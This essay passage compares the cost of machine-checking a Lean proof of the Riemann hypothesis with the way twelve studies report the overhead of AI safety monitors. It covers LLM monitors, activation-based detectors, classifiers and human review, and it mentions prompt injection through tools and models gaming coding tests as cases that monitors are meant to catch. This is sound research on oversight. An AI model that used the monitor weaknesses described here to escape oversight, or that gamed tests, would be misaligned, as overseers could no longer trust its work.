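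A computer first compiles the files, which turns the code into a complete list of logical steps. A small program called a kernel then checks every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports times for two independent kernels, nanoda and con-leche, on the long version of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check of the short version. The compilation times come from a Chinese news article, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

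| Version | Work | Hardware | Wall time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million lines | Compiling | High-end cloud machine | 21 hours |
| 17 million lines | Checking with nanoda | 80 threads | 27 min 42 s |
| 17 million lines | Checking with con-leche | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | 3 min 15 s |
| 76,000 lines | Compiling | 12 cores, 24 GB of memory | 1 to 2 hours |
| 76,000 lines | Comparing the statements and checking with six kernels | University cluster | 5 hours |

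The table's checking times for the short and long proofs cover different work, so they don't show that the short proof takes 90 times longer to check. The short proof's five hours cover six kernels, while the long proof's three minutes cover one fast kernel working on a file that somebody else had already compiled and exported. Some kernels also use only one thread. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Lean's default kernel was still working through the long proof's exported file on the morning of 22 November.

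The natural alternative to checking a proof by machine is to have an expert read it. According to Maier, a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. If each page took ten minutes, one person would need about 42,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, to read it once.

Formal checking doesn't always take less work than the alternative. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a project that used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. Nobody doubted the result, but building the code took over 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer. Writing formal proofs also used to take a lot of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. Langley expects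 language models to automate much of that work.

Building a reliable checker takes work, however many proofs it later checks. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that a second kernel, nanoda, also accepted it, so running two kernels doesn't guarantee protection. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes building a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Breitner began on 30 July and spent several weeks on a design that proved too slow. The final version, con-leche, shipped with Lean by mid-October. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche can check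 all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Everyone who checks a Lean proof can use con-leche without repeating the work of building it, although a bug in its compiler could still let an error through.

### Confirming what the theorem says

A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so a person has to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

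For the Riemann hypothesis, there was little left to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for all five theorems in the release, or 24 with the list of axioms. The main statement was already in Mathlib from earlier work, which Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). That statement still needed expert attention. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude the point 1, and two other mathematicians noticed. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false and impossible to prove.

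The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the theorem's statement and its proof one day after the release. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly matched Mathlib's, and dozens of people reported compiling the code. The document doesn't total the hours they spent or the years of work on Mathlib that made the check so quick.

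Other theorems require much more reading. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. At an assumed minute per line, reading them would take about 93 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the Riemann release. Xena also examined 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so a kernel could accept all of the code without checking that theorem.

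## How published studies report overhead

A report on checking a formal proof can state the hardware, the running time and the number of lines left for a person to read. None of the twelve works on AI oversight compared below gives the equivalent of all three for its own method.

The twelve works date from 2025 and 2026. Two are company announcements, five are papers on monitors, three are benchmarks and two are timed studies of human reviewers. They were hand-picked to cover the main ways of stating a cost. All of them discuss cost in some form, so reporting across the field is probably worse than they suggest. Four of them show what can go wrong when cost is stated as a share of compute, a token count, a time in seconds or a price.

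### A share of "total compute"

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of "total compute".

The announcement doesn't define the total. If the total is all the computation used to serve the product, including the safety reasoning, then everything else takes 84% and the overhead is 16 ÷ 84, or 19%. If the total excludes the safety reasoning, the overhead is 16%. If the total includes training as well as serving, the overhead on the running service could be much higher. For example, if training took half of the total, serving would take the other half, with 16 points for safety reasoning and 34 for everything else, an overhead of 47%.

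OpenAI's 16% and Anthropic's 1% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI spends 16 times as much on oversight. Anthropic's figure is for one model's traffic and for classifiers that detect help with weapons of mass destruction, while Safety Reasoner also reviews content about self-harm and checks images and videos during generation. The 16% is the maximum over several launches, and OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computation, so the usual share is probably lower. The 16% may also leave out the small classifiers that select content for Safety Reasoner in areas such as biology, whereas Anthropic's figure covers both stages of its cascade.

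A share of compute also doesn't measure delay. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues, so part of the 16% may add no waiting time.

Some of that computation replaces the fixed cost of training a classifier. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, and its developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Safety Reasoner instead reads the new policy along with the content. A company that often changes its policies might therefore save money overall, even though it uses more computation on each item. It may lose some accuracy, since OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its open reasoning models.

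### Tokens read and written

The formula that Pramod and colleagues use has no undefined total, because it multiplies the tokens a monitor reads and writes by their prices. Take a conversation of N messages with L tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads N × L tokens. One that rereads the whole history after every message reads L tokens the first time, 2L the second time, and so on:

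> tokens read = L × (1 + 2 + … + N) = L × N × (N + 1) ÷ 2

Over N messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole transcript after each message reads (N + 1) ÷ 2 times as many tokens as one that reads each message once. For 50 messages of 200 tokens, it reads 255,000 tokens instead of 10,000, or 25.5 times as many.

The next table lists the cost of running several monitors on this conversation at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Haiku 4.5, which are $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A short verdict takes 60 tokens, and a long one with written reasoning takes 3,000. The agent writes every second message.

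| Monitor reads | Gives a verdict | Verdict | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | After every message | Short | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| Whole history | After every message | Short | 255,000 | 3,000 | 27.0 |
| Whole history | After the agent's messages | Short | 130,000 | 1,500 | 13.8 |
| Latest message | After every message | Long | 10,000 | 150,000 | 76.0 |
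| Whole history | After every message | Long | 255,000 | 150,000 | 100.5 |

Rereading makes the bill 11 times larger when verdicts are short but only a third larger when they are long, because writing costs far more than reading.

The gap between short and long verdicts is realistic. When Pramod and colleagues asked monitors to reason before giving a verdict, Google's Gemma 4 wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens and Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many. The reasoning raised Gemma's AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 and lowered Qwen's with every type of prompt they tried.

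A change with less overhead helped much more against prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. A Gemma monitor that judged the whole conversation after every message had an AUROC of 0.521, barely better than chance. A version that judged the agent's latest action, and ran only after the agent's own messages, made fewer verdicts and had an AUROC of 0.985.

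The formula uses a single price for reading, but suppliers often charge less for text that a model has recently read. With a 90% discount on the 245,000 repeated tokens, reading the history would cost about 3.5 cents instead of 25.5. The formula also counts only one reading of the text, however many times the monitor scores it. That is correct if the server can produce several answers from one reading. If the supplier returns only one answer per request, scoring each message five times requires paying for five readings, which cost $1.28.

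The formula omits human review and waiting time. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. At the hypothetical service's $6 per flag, reviewing false alarms at that rate would cost 60 cents per harmless conversation, more than twice the 27 cents for the rereading monitor. A stricter limit may be unachievable. In the core tests on Gemma, no threshold met a 2% limit for five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type.

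Real traffic also includes conversations in which the agent refuses a harmful request. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, even though the refusal had left no harm to prevent.

Higher token use can be a sign that a monitor is broken. When Pramod and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings, it used up its output limit on reasoning before giving a score. Output rose from about 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per conversation, while one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, no better than chance.

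### Seconds on a named machine

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, report overhead as time measured on an Apple M3 Ultra with 96 gigabytes of memory. Their monitor, DART, reads an agent's activations after each new message or tool result and measures how far the activations have moved in a direction associated with harm. It raises a flag when the sum of these movements over the conversation passes a threshold.

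DART added between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per step, depending on the agent's model. An agent with 8 billion parameters took 3.9 seconds to write a step of 256 tokens, so DART's overhead for that agent was somewhere between 4% and 14%.

Wang and colleagues timed the least favourable implementation, in which DART rereads the whole context in a separate pass. A version built into the serving software could use the activations the agent has already produced and would need only one short calculation. That calculation took about 0.02 milliseconds, roughly 1/10,000 as long as the separate pass.

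They therefore call their measured times an upper bound. That bound applies to the implementation but not to longer tasks, because the contexts in the test reached only a few thousand tokens and rereading 100,000 would take far longer. The percentage overhead also depends on how much the agent writes. An agent that wrote 64 tokens per step would finish each step in about a quarter of the time, roughly quadrupling the percentage. On a data-centre chip, which can do more arithmetic for each number it fetches, rereading would probably take up a smaller share of the step.

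The times also leave out what happens after a flag, when the agent receives a warning and rewrites its next action. On one of the two benchmarks, DART caught every attack but flagged an average of 12% of harmless conversations, and the share of harmless conversations that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 85%. On the other, it caught 60% to 85% of attacks and raised no false alarms.

Wang and colleagues compared the cost of DART with that of a method that simulates an agent's possible next actions and has a model judge them. The second method's original models were unavailable, so they re-created it with a general-purpose model of 4 billion parameters. The re-created version took 6.7 seconds per step, 12 to 48 times as long as DART. They compared only cost because the substitute model would have made a test of accuracy unfair. The result is useful for an operator who needs quick answers,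 but the slower method might catch attacks that DART misses.

### A limit on price per token

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focused mainly on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because monitors are expensive to deploy. It tested 22 language models as monitors by having them judge 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehaviour such as writing insecure code or gaming a test.

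This limit excludes models that few operators could afford to run on all their traffic, but it doesn't measure the cost of a check. In the simplest test format, the monitor answers only yes or no. If it reads 3,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes 5 at $10 per million, reading costs 0.6 cents and writing costs 0.005 cents. The limit applies only to the writing cost, which is less than 1% of the bill.

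The limit can also favour the more expensive monitor. A model priced at $1 per million output tokens that generates 6,000 reasoning tokens costs 0.6 cents for output, while a model priced at $10 per million that generates 60 tokens costs 0.06 cents.

As a monitor, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 missed far less misbehaviour than the ordinary version of the same size. Yang and colleagues give miss rates and false alarm rates in their main results but no cost per check, so an operator can't tell how much the improvement would cost. Monitors that missed less also tended to raise more false alarms.

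Price per token also excludes the cost of training. When Yang and colleagues trained the ordinary version to detect insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task. An operator who wanted to catch both problems would have to pay for more training data or a second monitor.

### Twelve works side by side

The table describes each work's main cost figure and whether the costs compared are for the same level of protection.

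| Work | Unit | What it counts | Denominator | Baseline | Equal protection | Human labour | Wall time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share of compute | Safety reasoning | "Total compute", undefined | None stated | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2026 announcement | Share of compute | Classifiers | Compute for Opus 4 traffic | No classifiers | No | No | No |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Relative compute | Classifiers and probe | Baseline's compute | Exchange classifier | Tested, not matched | No | No |
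| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Share of compute | Monitor | Monitored model's compute | Separate classifiers | Roughly | No | No |
| Kramár and colleagues | API expense | Language-model calls | Baseline's expense | Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Seconds per step | Extra pass and calculation | None | Re-created simulation | No | No | Yes |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Parameters | Parts of the probe used | None | Probes of the same size | No, equal budget | No | No |
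| Pramod and colleagues | Tokens per conversation | Monitor's output | None | Same prompt without reasoning | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Dollars per million tokens | List price of output | None | None | No | No | No |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Share of cases | Cases sent to clinicians | All cases | Other AI systems | Roughly | Yes | No |
| Worledge and colleagues | Seconds per requirement | Reviewer's time | Time without the assistant | Unaided reviewers | Tested, not matched | Yes | Reviewer only |
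| Yue and colleagues | Minutes per paper | Reviewer's time | None | Unaided reviewers | Tested, not matched | Yes | Reviewer only |

The twelve works report overhead in eight kinds of unit. Nine works measure computation or its price and three measure human work, but none adds the two together in its main figure. Chatrath and colleagues' formula includes both, though their headline results give only the share of cases that clinicians would review. Studies of protocols for containing untrusted models often express overhead as a cap on the share of outputs that people may audit, and some now report costs in money.

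Researchers may have measured an item that the table marks "no". Anthropic, for example, reports its testers' hours separately from the 1%. Pramod and colleagues estimate that generating their benchmark took 8 to 11 hours on an H200 data-centre chip, a fixed overhead that many papers would omit.

The table covers only twelve hand-picked works, so it can't show how common any of these practices is. It also can't show which monitor adds the least overhead, because most of the works don't give the details needed to convert one unit into another.

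### Reasons for thin reporting

Confidentiality is a serious obstacle for companies, and is why Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave only illustrative costs for several monitors. A range based on the real architecture, such as "between 0.01% and 0.1%", would have been more useful. It would reveal little about the model, but an operator could see from it that the monitor's computation is negligible. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for leaving a denominator undefined. OpenAI could say whether its total includes training without disclosing anything about how its models work.

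Companies can also use ratios to keep details confidential, but if a company reports only that its new monitor costs a tenth as much as its old one, outsiders can't estimate how much the new one costs.

Prices change, so a cost in dollars soon goes out of date. Token counts last longer if the monitor stays the same. The rereading monitor in the 50-message example costs 27 cents at Haiku 4.5's prices. The same numbers of tokens would cost $4.05 at the prices Anthropic listed for Opus 4, which were $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Readers need the token counts to redo this calculation when prices change.

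Differences in hardware are a reason to report more than one measure. Wang and colleagues' upper bound shows that DART's overhead is acceptable on a particular machine for conversations of a particular length. But two methods can't be ranked by their upper bounds, because the one with the higher bound may be faster.

Oldfield and colleagues avoid the hardware problem by using the number of parameters to estimate computation, and they checked that it correlates with other measures. This is reasonable for their probes, which use each weight about once per prompt, but it would be misleading for a monitor that writes out its reasoning and so uses each weight thousands of times.

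They also published their code, so an operator can time the probes on its own machines. Pramod and colleagues plan to release every score their monitors gave, which would let others apply a different threshold without rerunning the monitors. Neither measure works fully for a model that only its developer can run, or for a hosted model that the supplier later changes or withdraws.

None of these obstacles explains why the computational studies leave out human review. Reporting how many minutes reviewers spend would not disclose a model's architecture, and the figure doesn't depend on the choice of chip. Researchers who test a monitor on stored conversations have no reviewers to time, but they can report the number of flags per thousand harmless conversations at a threshold an operator might use. The operator can then multiply that number by its own cost per flag. The timed human studies could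 add the API bill and the time the AI takes to produce each report.
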